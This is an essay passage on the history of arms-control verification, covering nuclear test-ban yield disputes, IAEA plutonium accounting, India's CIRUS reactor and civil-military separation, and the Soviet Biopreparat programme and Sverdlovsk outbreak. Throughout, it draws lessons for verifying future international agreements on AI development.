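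The two countries did this in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. Both teams used hydrodynamic methods, which track the shock wave close to the explosion. In the American version, CORRTEX, engineers lower a cable down a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the wave's speed indicates the yield. Scientists compared these measurements with the seismic signals from the same explosions and confirmed the bias, so the correction that critics had called an excuse was right in principle. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, credits the experiment with opening the way to ratification in December 1990.

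### Adequate for what?

American officials had different ideas about what verification was for. In 1959 Secretary of State Christian Herter would accept an imperfect system if cheats ran a serious risk of being caught. Conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted something close to certainty. In the 1970s governments defended their treaties as "adequately" verifiable, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration demanded "effective" verification instead.

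Paul Nitze's test covered only militarily significant violations, so small ones could still go unnoticed, even though the new word sounded stricter. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, an essay on a proposed ban on making nuclear material for bombs, explains that Secretary of State James Baker later tightened the test. He wanted the United States to be able to detect patterns of marginal violations too, even if they posed no immediate danger.

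A series of 160-kiloton tests would have broken the threshold treaty without giving the Soviet Union much of an advantage. Verification that could not detect them might therefore have met Nitze's standard but not Baker's. The treaty's negotiators had been more relaxed than either man, agreeing that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations.

The required accuracy also changed. In 1974 American officials considered a factor of two good enough. By the late 1980s the Reagan administration wanted a factor of 1.3, which would place the true yield of a test measured at 150 kilotons between 115 and 195. That was also the claimed accuracy of CORRTEX, the method the administration was promoting. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that many people thought the standard had been chosen to match CORRTEX. It also estimated that seismic methods could do about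 as well once scientists had calibrated the Soviet site.

Van der Vink and Paine (1993) go further in *The politics of verification*, arguing that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties and then treated them as a fatal flaw. In their view, the real obstacle was that several administrations did not want to stop testing. Their account agrees closely with the Office of Technology Assessment's, but the two are not independent, because van der Vink directed the earlier study.

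In *The Politics of Verification*, Nancy Gallagher (1999) follows the test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton and finds that American assumptions about verification repeatedly shaped the domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreements. Mark Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, applies her work to AI in *Proving the Negative* (2026). He writes that a government can use instruments to estimate how likely it is to miss a violation, but politicians have to decide how much of that risk to accept.

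On this view, both sides in the cavity dispute could argue in good faith. Muffling was physically possible, so opponents of a ban could cite the conditions that made cheating easiest, while supporters could cite the cost, the difficulty and the consequences of getting caught. The Office of Technology Assessment compares the decision to one about a treaty that keeps two countries on opposite banks of a frozen river. How thin the ice must be to deter people from crossing depends on how deep the water is and what they want from the other side.

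Even if the standard is a political choice, as Gallagher argues, some standards can be more reasonable than others, and people who demand more evidence can be sincere. Some of the doubt in 1959 came from an honest mistake, which White House scientists who favoured a ban helped to publicise. Measurements can also sometimes settle an argument. After 1988 it was much harder to claim that the geological correction was a political invention, whatever one thought of the treaty.

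### What a clean inspection is worth

A calculation shows which parts of such a dispute can be settled by evidence. Suppose 1,000 governments have made the same pledge and 200 of them are cheating, so the chance that any one of them is cheating is 20 per cent before any inspection. Each inspection catches a cheat half the time and, we assume for now, never raises a false alarm.

After one round of inspections, 100 of the cheats have been caught. The other 100 have passed, along with all 800 honest governments, so a government that passes has a 100 in 900 chance of being a cheat, or 11 per cent. If the inspections are independent, three rounds leave only 25 undetected cheats among 825 governments with clean records, and the chance falls to 3 per cent. In general, if *p* is the initial chance of cheating and *d* the chance that an inspection catches a cheat, then after *n* clean inspections

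$$P(\text{cheating}) = \frac{p(1-d)^n}{p(1-d)^n + (1-p)}$$

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

Now suppose that 60 per cent of the cheats break their pledges only in places that inspectors never visit. Three rounds of inspections cannot catch those 120 governments, and they also miss ten of the other 80 cheats. A government with three clean inspections now has a 130 in 930 chance of being a cheat, or 14 per cent. Seven clean inspections of the same places would lower this only to 13 per cent, and further inspections there would barely reduce it.

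This matters for the dispute over whether to have three inspections or seven. In the first version of the example, going from three to seven would reduce the remaining doubt from 3 per cent to 0.2 per cent. But inspectors under a test ban would have gone where seismometers had recorded something suspicious. If a cheat could muffle an explosion enough to avoid detection, inspectors would have had no reason to visit. Better seismometers would then have been more useful than four extra inspections. Similarly, inspectors working from a list of declared data centres would have no reason to visit one that had been left off it.

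Suppose an inspection wrongly accuses an honest government 10 per cent of the time. One round of inspections then produces 100 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so a government that sets off an alarm has a 56 per cent chance of being a cheat. An alarm is therefore a good reason to investigate, but not to abandon a treaty. More inspections also bring more false alarms. If the errors are independent, an honest government that accepts seven visits has a 52 per cent chance of at least one false accusation, compared with 27 per cent for three visits.

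People who start with different suspicions will also draw different conclusions from identical results:

| Initial chance of cheating | After three clean inspections | After three clean inspections, if 60% of cheats are out of reach | After one alarm, with a 10% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 3% | 21% |
| 20% | 3% | 14% | 56% |
| 50% | 11% | 39% | 83% |

The clean-inspection columns assume no false alarms. Enough good evidence would eventually bring the three observers' estimates together, but only if inspectors can reach the places where cheating would take place. When they cannot, someone who initially put the chance of cheating at 50 per cent can reasonably distrust a spotless record. Even observers who agree on the probability may disagree about whether it is low enough. A 3 per cent chance of cheating might be tolerable for a limit on the size of a few test explosions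 but intolerable for a ban on a weapon that could decide a war.

The numbers in the example are invented, and real inspectors seldom know any of them. In 1959, Harold Brown thought an on-site inspection had only a very small chance of finding a hidden nuclear test. For pledges about military AI use, nobody has a record of past inspections from which to estimate that chance.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

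Daley argues that disputes over proof could be worse for AI, because each attempt to solve one problem aggravates another. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare very large training runs in advance and let a joint body check the records. A government fears that the other side will use those records for spying, so it restricts what it hands over. This makes the other side less sure that the government is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use the remaining doubt to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and revives the fear of spying.

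AI may speed up this cycle because it can also analyse evidence. A series of bare reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are, especially when combined with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity data. The inspected country also has to worry about what a more capable system could extract from the same records in ten years, so it may offer less access as its rival's analysis improves. Daley concludes that a technically better monitor can make an agreement less likely.

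The nuclear record partly supports Daley. The American standard for measuring yields rose as a more intrusive instrument became available, and Khrushchev's fear of spies kept inspectors out. But between 1960 and 1963 the American demand for inspections fell from 20 a year to seven while seismology improved, the opposite of what the cycle would predict. The dispute over yields ended when the Soviet Union let American scientists measure an explosion at its test site. The cycle is therefore a risk, but one that governments have sometimes escaped. Daley's case that AI will make escape harder is plausible, but no AI agreement has existed on which to test it.

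His main remedy is "filterability". The monitoring system should separate the answer to the agreed question from everything else, instead of relying only on inspectors' promises to ignore secrets they come across. The inspected party should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. For a limit on training, the joint body might learn only whether a run stayed below the limit, and both sides would have tested how much else an analyst could work out from repeated answers.

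Daley also wants experts to attack the system in advance, using threat models that both sides have accepted. Independent teams would repeat the tests and publish the range of uncertainty, while a trusted panel would keep the details of evasion methods secret. If a critic later claimed that a cheat could easily escape detection, people could check that claim against the test results. Opponents could still reject the agreement, but they would find it harder to invent a new technical objection whenever a deal came close.

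Daley would start this work before negotiators commit to positions. An international group of seismologists, the Group of Scientific Experts, spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI changes too fast for that timetable, so he proposes short rounds of testing that scientists, companies and government agencies could begin unofficially. He would also have the parties agree beforehand on penalties and rapid inspections, so that a warning comes in time to act on it.

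Daley acknowledges the limits of these remedies and expects them to slow the cycle without breaking it. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that filterability would work across a whole agreement against a determined intelligence service. Filterability also cannot restrict what that service learns from its own satellites and spies. The expert panel will be of little use if one government distrusts its members. The remedies also depend on both governments wanting an agreement. A country that expects its lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to give its rival early warning, however discreet the inspectors are.

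## Can inspectors keep a civilian nuclear programme civilian?

The test-ban negotiators argued over how many inspections would be enough. Twelve years before they met in Geneva, a panel advising the US government had concluded that no number of inspections would be enough for nuclear energy as a whole. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, chaired the panel, which reported to a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department. At the time, most people who hoped to control the atomic bomb wanted nations to promise not to build it and inspectors to check that they kept their word. The panel's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) started from the same idea but ultimately rejected it.

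### Owning the mine instead of inspecting it

A reactor that produces power also produces plutonium, which can fuel other reactors or go into a bomb. If states only had to promise to use such reactors peacefully, their neighbours would have little else to rely on, and the fear that the promise was false would tempt them to start secret weapons programmes of their own.

Inspection would also be unpleasant work. The panel cited an estimate that guarding against theft at a single uranium enrichment plant would take 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank and track where scientists, and probably students, worked. Companies would worry about their industrial secrets, and the panel expected Americans to resent all this as much as anyone. It doubted that good scientists would want to spend their careers looking for bad faith. But inspectors who did no research would fall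 behind, and might not recognise a factory that used a principle they didn't know.

The panel therefore proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. Its report, usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, explains the advantage with the example of a mine. When countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to find out what each one intends to do with the ore. If only the authority could mine it, any other mine would be a violation as soon as it opened, so inspectors would still be needed but would not have to judge the owner's purpose.

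Control of atomic energy depended on the fact that nobody could make nuclear explosives or power on a large scale without starting from uranium, which occurs in rich deposits in relatively few places. Barnard and colleagues pointed out that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

The United States took an amended version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The original plan would have placed uneven burdens on countries. The United States would have had to share its knowledge in stages, and Acheson's committee thought that even the first stage might cut the time a well-equipped country needed to build a bomb from five years to four. But the plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs, while every other country would have given up the right to start. No government has tried international ownership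 on this scale, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. Governments have tried promises with inspections many times, and an early attempt in India went much as the panel had feared.

### CIRUS and the "peaceful" explosion

In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor as development aid. According to the archive entry *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada would pay the external costs of designing, building and supervising it, and India would use it for peaceful purposes only. The United States sold India the reactor's heavy water on condition that India used it for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". The reactor, later called CIRUS, started up in 1960. It was never under IAEA safeguards. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn notes that these did not exist when Canada supplied the reactor.

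Uranium fuel gradually turns into plutonium in a reactor, but fuel left in for a long time also builds up forms of plutonium that make bombs harder to design. Anyone who wants weapons-grade plutonium therefore takes the fuel out early. Hughes (1964), in *Indian Nuclear Weapons Development*, a US intelligence memorandum, discussed a report that India was changing the fuel in its CIRUS reactor every six months, an interval quite short for ordinary research and ideal for making weapons-grade plutonium. Hughes concluded that India had decided to have such plutonium available on demand, or at least the capacity to make it.

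Around 1970 India stopped releasing statistics on its plutonium production. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned India not to use Canadian plutonium in any kind of nuclear device, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). In a telegram to its embassy in Delhi, the State Department (1970) gave the American position that peaceful nuclear explosives use the same technology as weapons, so developing one was "tantamount" to developing the other. That November, the United States formally warned India. Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* reports India's reply that it did not intend to develop nuclear weapons but had wide scope to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose.

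On 18 May 1974, India set off a nuclear device more than 100 metres underground. Two hours later its foreign secretary, Kewal Singh, told the senior American diplomat in Delhi that this had been a peaceful experiment, relevant to mining and earth moving, and that India remained opposed to military uses. The American replied that nobody could tell a peaceful nuclear explosion from a military one, Schneider recorded in *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State*.

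Before India's test, the United States and the Soviet Union both had programmes to use peaceful nuclear explosions for civil engineering, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised to share the benefits with countries that gave up nuclear weapons. But the treaty banned those countries from making any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose. India had refused to sign it, arguing that it discriminated against states without nuclear weapons. The CIRUS agreements used only the word "peaceful". In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a second cable sent on the day of the test, Schneider (1974) reported that India did not accept the American reading of the heavy-water contract. He had also reviewed earlier Indian statements and found no attempt to deceive.

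The suppliers' safeguards were weak as well. A month after the test, Henry Kissinger admitted to Canada's foreign minister that the American safeguards had been "lousy", according to *Memorandum of Conversation, 'Indian Nuclear Explosion'* (1974). In August, American officials were still unsure whether US heavy water had helped make the plutonium. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) urged the government to ask India, partly because other countries would be watching the US reaction.

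With stricter inspections, Canada could have learned when plutonium left the reactor site and how much, but inspections could not have settled whether a "peaceful" bomb was allowed. Canada treated India's test as a breach and ended its nuclear cooperation. Joseph Cirincione, an American opponent of later nuclear trade with India, told Dawn that India now admits it was testing a weapon design. Scholars still disagree about why India carried out the test. *The Imagined Arsenal*, a study of the Indian programme, describes explanations ranging from a long-term strategic plan to the domestic and foreign politics of the moment.

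### One limit for both kinds of explosion

The superpowers had the same difficulty with each other. Either side could have evaded their 1974 limit of 150 kilotons on weapons tests by claiming that a larger test was a peaceful explosion, such as one to dig a canal. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, signed in May 1976, closed this gap by applying the same limit to any single peaceful explosion. Explosions at declared weapons test sites counted as weapons tests and all others counted as peaceful, so neither side had to determine what a device was for.

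A briefing for allies in the State Department's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* explains that the negotiators had put considerable effort into finding a way to allow larger civilian blasts. They found none that would keep the military benefits out. Engineers could still set off several explosions close together, up to a total of 1,500 kilotons, but a group like this might hide one explosion that was too large or one that nobody had declared. The amount of access therefore rose with the planned total:

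| Planned total yield | What the other side could do under the 1976 terms |
|---|---|
| Below 100 kilotons | Monitor remotely, using data supplied in advance |
| 100 to 150 kilotons | Send observers if both sides agreed that they were needed |
| 150 to 500 kilotons, in a group | Send observers to measure each explosion from its shock wave |
| 500 to 1,500 kilotons, in a group | Also place seismometers on the site to catch an undeclared explosion |

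The Soviet Union had never before agreed to observers on its own territory. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that President Ford called the treaty a historic milestone at the signing. But by the time it entered into force in December 1990, both countries had stopped carrying out peaceful nuclear explosions, so no observer ever monitored one under the treaty.

This solution prevented civil engineers from using large single explosions, even for honest projects. It worked only because both countries already had the bomb. A 150-kiloton limit removed most of the military benefit the superpowers could get from a "civilian" blast. But a country with no tested weapon can learn nearly everything that matters from even a small explosion, so the treaty offered no solution to the Indian case.

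### Counting plutonium

Most civilian nuclear work involves no explosions, and the IAEA relies on safeguards to monitor it. A state declares its nuclear plants and the material in them, and the operator keeps accounts. Inspectors check the accounts by counting items, weighing containers and taking samples. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what moves in and out of sensitive areas. Markin says nuclear accounting aims to confirm that everything is present, detect a loss in time, and estimate how much is missing and from where.

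At a plant that handles plutonium as powder or liquid, nobody can count items, so inspectors use a material balance:

$$\text{missing} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}$$

Suppose a plant starts the year with 60 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and ends with 62 kg. The balance shows 8 kg missing. The IAEA calls 8 kg of plutonium a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture.

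But every figure in the balance is a measurement, with some error. If the combined error is 1 per cent of the 800 kg that the plant handles, the result has a standard deviation of 8 kg. A plant that has diverted nothing will then often appear to have lost or gained several kilograms, so inspectors have to decide how large a discrepancy should raise the alarm. To keep the false-alarm rate to no more than 5 per cent, they must set the threshold at 1.65 standard deviations, or about 13 kg.

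A thief who takes 8 kg will usually stay below that threshold, and the chance of an alarm is only 26 per cent. Taking 13 kg raises it to about half, because the measurement is as likely to come out too low as too high. To be 95 per cent sure of an alarm, the true loss has to be another 1.65 standard deviations above the threshold:

$$(1.65 + 1.65) \times 8\ \text{kg} \approx 26\ \text{kg}$$

This is more than three significant quantities. Limiting a plant to one false alarm in a thousand years requires an even higher threshold, which raises the smallest loss inspectors can reliably detect to 38 kg.

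Counting more often helps inspectors detect sudden thefts. The plant handles about 67 kg a month, so the error in a monthly balance falls to about 0.7 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect a loss of just over 2 kg in a single month. But the operator might have to stop work and clean out the pipes 12 times a year. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate each month, an honest plant would set off at least one alarm in almost half of all years. And if a scale always reads 1 per cent wrong, the monthly errors add up to 8 kg over the year instead of cancelling out. A mistake about the geology of the Soviet test site similarly affected every estimate of yield there.

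Marvin Miller of MIT found in 1990 that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at large plutonium plants, for technical and political reasons, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*. Others think the goals are too lenient. The center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the significant quantity for plutonium (the amount treated as enough for one bomb) should be about 1 kg, an eighth of the IAEA's figure. By that standard, a 26 kg loss would be enough for about 26 bombs.

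Cameras and seals are useful because they work without weighing the material. A thief who stays below the threshold still has to carry the plutonium out of the building. If cameras and radiation detectors at the exits have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, independently of the accounts, the chance that 8 kg leaves undetected falls from 74 per cent to 15 per cent. When inspectors seal a container they have already measured, they do not have to measure it again, so its contents add no new measurement error.

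Cameras break down, and a container leaving by the approved exit may hold more plutonium than its label says. According to Schneider's second cable, Canada's nuclear regulator thought in 1972 that India could easily divert enough material for a first bomb and pass it off as scrap or processing losses. Inspectors therefore also have to measure waste, although operators usually know less accurately how much material is in their waste than in their product.

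When inspectors find a discrepancy, the agency can ask questions and report to its board. The board can refer a state to the UN Security Council, but only the council can impose sanctions (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Safeguards were designed to warn other governments, which then have to act.

### What Iraq left out of its accounts

A perfect material balance covers only the material that the state has declared. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and before the Gulf War the IAEA regularly checked its research-reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found it there. Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb at the same site, in buildings that the inspectors did not visit.

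After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider access, and in 1991 they discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium with large electromagnets. The United States had used this method at Oak Ridge in the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient. Few people expected anyone to use such an old method, and inspectors had missed the factory before the war. Lilienthal's panel had worried that inspectors would miss a factory built on a new principle.

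The IAEA already had the right to check that Iraq had declared everything, but it lacked the information and access to do so. The Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the agency's board approved in 1997, was meant to supply both. A state that adopts it reports on its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit other buildings on a nuclear site, sometimes at two hours' notice, and can go to undeclared places to resolve a question. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust, because even a few particles of enriched uranium may reveal work that the state has denied. The host can insist on managed access, which limits what inspectors see in order to protect sensitive information.

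Well over 100 states have accepted the protocol, but it is voluntary, and inspectors still need to know where to look. An opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Wasil and colleagues recount that the IAEA then inspected the sites and found that Iran had broken its obligations. The case shows how useful an outside tip can be, even to an agency with inspectors already in the country. It doesn't show that the protocol fails, because Iran had not adopted it at the time.

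### India draws a line

India tested nuclear weapons openly in 1998 and remained outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so most suppliers would not sell it reactors or fuel. In July 2005 President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to end this isolation if India separated its civilian nuclear programme from its military one and put the civilian part under safeguards.

India's 2006 plan was to put 14 of its 22 power reactors, including those under construction, under IAEA safeguards by 2014. Six of the 14 were imported or foreign-assisted reactors that were already covered or due to be. The other eight were Indian-built reactors at Rajasthan, Kakrapar and Narora. The remaining eight power reactors, at Madras, Kaiga and Tarapur, stayed outside safeguards, as did India's fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium well suited to weapons. The CIRUS reactor never came under safeguards.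 India shut it down in 2010, as promised, but kept the plutonium the reactor had already made.

India decided for itself which of its reactors were civilian. Supplying electricity to the public grid did not make a reactor civilian, and India could leave a reactor off the civilian list because it stood in a complex with military importance, even if it normally did no military work. India left off the two Madras reactors for this reason. The Tarapur site is split, with two old American-built reactors under safeguards and two newer Indian ones outside them. India also decides whether each new reactor it builds is civilian.

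This made the promise easier to check, though it looks generous to India. Inspectors check that nuclear material in the listed reactors does not go into weapons, and they don't have to judge what a reactor is for. Indian engineers may take their knowledge between the civilian and military programmes, and India may make as much plutonium as it likes in the unlisted reactors. Inspectors also don't need to search for facilities missing from the list, as they would in a country that had promised to have no weapons programme. India's version of the Additional Protocol therefore leaves out the wider access that Iraq's deception had prompted, and mostly covers exports.

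American supporters of the deal pointed out that inspectors would see more of India's nuclear industry than before. Opponents replied that the separation restrained India very little, because it left eight power reactors available for bomb-making. Both claims are true, but the two sides disagreed about whether the pledge was supposed to limit India's weapons or only to keep foreign supplies out of them.

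### The problem of freed uranium

Foreign uranium can also help a weapons programme without being used in it. Suppose India mines 300 tonnes of uranium a year and its civilian reactors need 250, which leaves 50 for making weapons plutonium. A foreign supplier then sells India 200 tonnes for its civilian reactors, and inspectors confirm that all of it stays in civilian use. The reactors now need only 50 tonnes of Indian uranium, so India has 250 tonnes available for weapons, five times as much as before, even though it has kept its pledge.

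These figures are invented, but people made the same argument about India, which was short of uranium in the mid-2000s and had to run its power reactors below capacity. K. Subrahmanyam, a leading Indian strategist, argued in 2005 that India should list as many reactors as possible as civilian, run them on imported fuel and save its own uranium for weapons. Zia Mian and three other physicists from India and Pakistan calculated in 2006 that the freed uranium could let India produce much more weapons plutonium. Some critics added that the suppliers would break their own promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to help other states acquire nuclear weapons.

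Ashley Tellis, an American analyst who had worked on the deal, disagreed. He thought India had enough uranium in the ground for any arsenal it might want, and that the shortage came from years of underinvestment in mines and mills. India was also making less weapons plutonium than it could have, so a lack of uranium was not limiting production. If he was right, imported fuel would give India more electricity but have little effect on its arsenal.

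The dispute is about what India would have done without the imports, which inspections of civilian reactors cannot reveal. By most outside estimates, India's arsenal has since grown by several warheads a year, far fewer than the dozens some critics thought possible. This fits Tellis's account, but it is also consistent with a government that had the extra uranium and chose not to use it. To find out more, outsiders would need to know how India divides its own uranium and how it runs its unlisted reactors, both of which it keeps secret. The US Congress asked for regular estimates of how much Indian uranium went into weapons, but these depend on intelligence because India has no duty to supply the figures.

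A supplier can avoid the problem only by negotiating a limit on the total material the buyer produces for weapons. India could have promised to make no more plutonium for weapons, or to mine no more uranium for them than before. It refused to limit its production of weapons material while Pakistan and China had accepted no such limit, and the United States decided the deal was worth having anyway.

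### What uranium has that software lacks

Nuclear inspectors can detect missing uranium or plutonium by measuring what a plant holds. If someone takes 8 kg, the plant has 8 kg less, and an inspector with accurate enough scales will notice. This method doesn't work for the weights of an AI model, because copying them leaves the original unchanged, however many copies go to a military laboratory. Inspectors can also seal a drum of plutonium to account for everything in it, but sealing a computer that holds one copy of the weights gives no assurance about the others.

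Uranium also comes from relatively few mines and must pass through large, specialised plants before it can go into a bomb. India could list its power reactors in a few lines, and inspectors could visit each one. Handling the material leaves traces that may last for years. But adapting an AI model for military use requires no special factory and leaves no contaminated dust, so by the 1946 panel's standard, software is much closer to clay than to uranium.

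Chips resemble uranium in that they are physical objects that few factories can make, and some researchers hope to account for the time chips spend on each job much as the IAEA accounts for plutonium. Even a perfect account would not stop civilian imports from freeing other chips for military use. If a country promises to use imported chips only for hospitals and universities, inspectors might confirm that it does so, but the country could then give its army the chips that the hospitals and universities used before.

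## What happened when civilian laboratories hid a weapons programme?

Microbes, like software and unlike uranium, can be copied. A laboratory with a few anthrax cells can grow as many more as it likes, so inspectors cannot detect a theft by looking for missing material. In any case, the treaty that bans biological weapons does not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and a year later founded a network of civilian institutes that worked on weapons. Sixteen years passed before an insider gave Western leaders evidence that they were willing to act on.

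### A treaty about purposes

*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes how diplomats, who used to negotiate about biological and chemical weapons together, came to treat them separately. In November 1969 the United States unexpectedly announced that it was ending its biological weapons programme, and Britain, which had already given up its own, proposed a separate ban on biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed a separate ban until 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975.

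The Convention bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no protective or other peaceful justification, but it doesn't list forbidden microbes or buildings. A United Nations expert group later had to find ways to apply this test. A country may keep anthrax and build a sealed chamber to study how it spreads through the air if the aim is a vaccine or a better mask, but the same chamber breaks the treaty if the aim is a weapon. A member that suspects another of a violation can call a consultative meeting or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. States had reached an agreement in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" by leaving out verification.

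### Biopreparat

The Soviet network was called Biopreparat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* describes it as a civilian drug and vaccine company with some forty research and production sites, including a dozen major complexes. Much of this cover was true, since roughly half of the staff worked on cures and antidotes, and by the 1980s Biopreparat was responsible for most of the country's biotechnological production. Its managers could therefore explain large fermenters and dangerous germs by pointing to real products.

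People who have studied the programme disagree about how central Biopreparat was. The Federation of American Scientists says it ran the whole Soviet effort. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the later inspections, describes it in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) as peripheral, supplying expertise, resources and a respectable appearance to a programme whose core lay in military sites. The sources may explain the disagreement. A National Defense University history notes that most of the available information comes from former Biopreparat employees, and that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about top-level decisions.

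By the mid-1980s, American and British intelligence had collected a good deal of material suggesting that the Soviet Union had started an offensive programme after 1975. But Kelly says it took a defector to get senior policymakers' attention.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

One reason for suspicion was an anthrax outbreak in April and May 1979 in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people east of the Ural Mountains. Soviet officials said people had caught the disease by eating meat from infected animals. American agencies said spores had escaped from a military microbiology facility in the city, known as Compound 19.

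The Soviet explanation had some basis, because anthrax had been present in livestock in the region since before 1917. In 1988 Soviet physicians presented their case in the United States, describing 96 patients, 79 of them with the intestinal form of the disease, and 64 deaths. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had been asking for years to investigate on site, and several of his colleagues found the account plausible but thought it needed more evidence.

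Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues reached Sverdlovsk in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) reconstructs the epidemic from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had drawn up to compensate families, the names on gravestones, notes that pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies, and interviews with survivors and relatives. The interviewers asked where each patient had been in the days before falling ill.

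The team knew both the home and workplace of 66 patients. Sixty of them had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Beyond the city, livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, the farthest 50 kilometres away. Contaminated meat would not be expected to cause cases along a straight line.

The date came from five patients who lived and worked outside the strip but had attended reserve classes at an army base inside it. The classes started on Monday 2 April. Local airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day, but came from that direction in fewer than 2 per cent of readings for the rest of the month. The first patients fell ill on 4 April.

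Critics had objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused far more cases close to the fence. Meselson and colleagues answered that a cloud widens as it drifts, so it reaches more people even as it thins. They calculated that the dose along the centre of the cloud fell by a factor of 40 between 0.3 and 3 kilometres from the source, but the total dose across its width fell by a factor of only four.

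This refuted the meat explanation fifteen years after the outbreak. It did not prove that the Soviet Union had broken the Convention, because a violation depends on what the anthrax was for. Officers at the facility said they had been developing a vaccine. The team estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, too little to show the scale of the work, and wrote that the activities at the compound remained unknown. Evidence about those activities came from personal accounts. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, was quoted in 1992 as saying that the KGB had admitted a military cause. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system.

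### What the defector opened

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late 1989. His description of the programme persuaded Margaret Thatcher and the first President Bush to confront Mikhail Gorbachev, who invited American and British experts to see for themselves. The governments spent months negotiating over the size of the team, vaccinations and the length of each visit, and the Soviet hosts used the time to clean up and rehearse cover stories.

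In January 1991 the experts visited four institutes that Pasechnik knew well. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep them out of the plague laboratories and the chambers for testing airborne germs. At Koltsova, technical staff said they were working on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. Only two laboratories in the world, one in Moscow and one in Atlanta, were supposed to hold the virus. In Leningrad, the hosts said the test chambers were for agricultural projects and the milling machines were for grinding salt.

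The Soviet side wanted return visits, and that December its team toured four American sites. The team saw what remained of the pre-1969 weapons programme, including derelict filling lines and decaying storage bunkers at Pine Bluff in Arkansas. The team claimed that the United States was keeping a weapons capability in reserve.

After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia, Britain and the United States set terms for the visits in a joint statement in September 1992. Russia said it had ended offensive research, halved the number of people in its military biological programmes and cut their research funding by 30 per cent, according to the text that the Federation of American Scientists published. It also agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with unrestricted access, sampling and interviews, as long as visitors respected commercial secrets. The three governments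 left military sites for later talks.

The inspections were more limited than promised. Yeltsin had already ordered an inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute, but when the investigators met that November, the American and British observers asked the questions while the Russians watched. The inquiry concluded that nothing improper was going on. Visitors to four sites in 1993 and 1994 found that Russia defined a "site" by its legal owner, so they could not enter an institute next door on the same land unless they gave up a visit elsewhere. They still saw large production lines in hardened buildings, test chambers and space for weapons-filling equipment, all dating from after the treaty took effect.

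### Pfizer's objections

In February 1994 Russian inspectors asked to visit two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer. One, at Vigo in Indiana, had been set up to make anthrax weapons at the end of the Second World War and was now a ruin. The other was at Groton in Connecticut. Pfizer had been drawn into a dispute between governments and had nothing to gain from the visits. It was so worried about its trade secrets that it let the inspectors in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thought the visits unlikely to have harmed the company, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry.

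The Russians also went to Evans Medical in Liverpool, which they believed made anthrax. The company had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War, using material from another supplier. With help from government advisers, it easily met the visitors' requests and showed them that it did no forbidden work.

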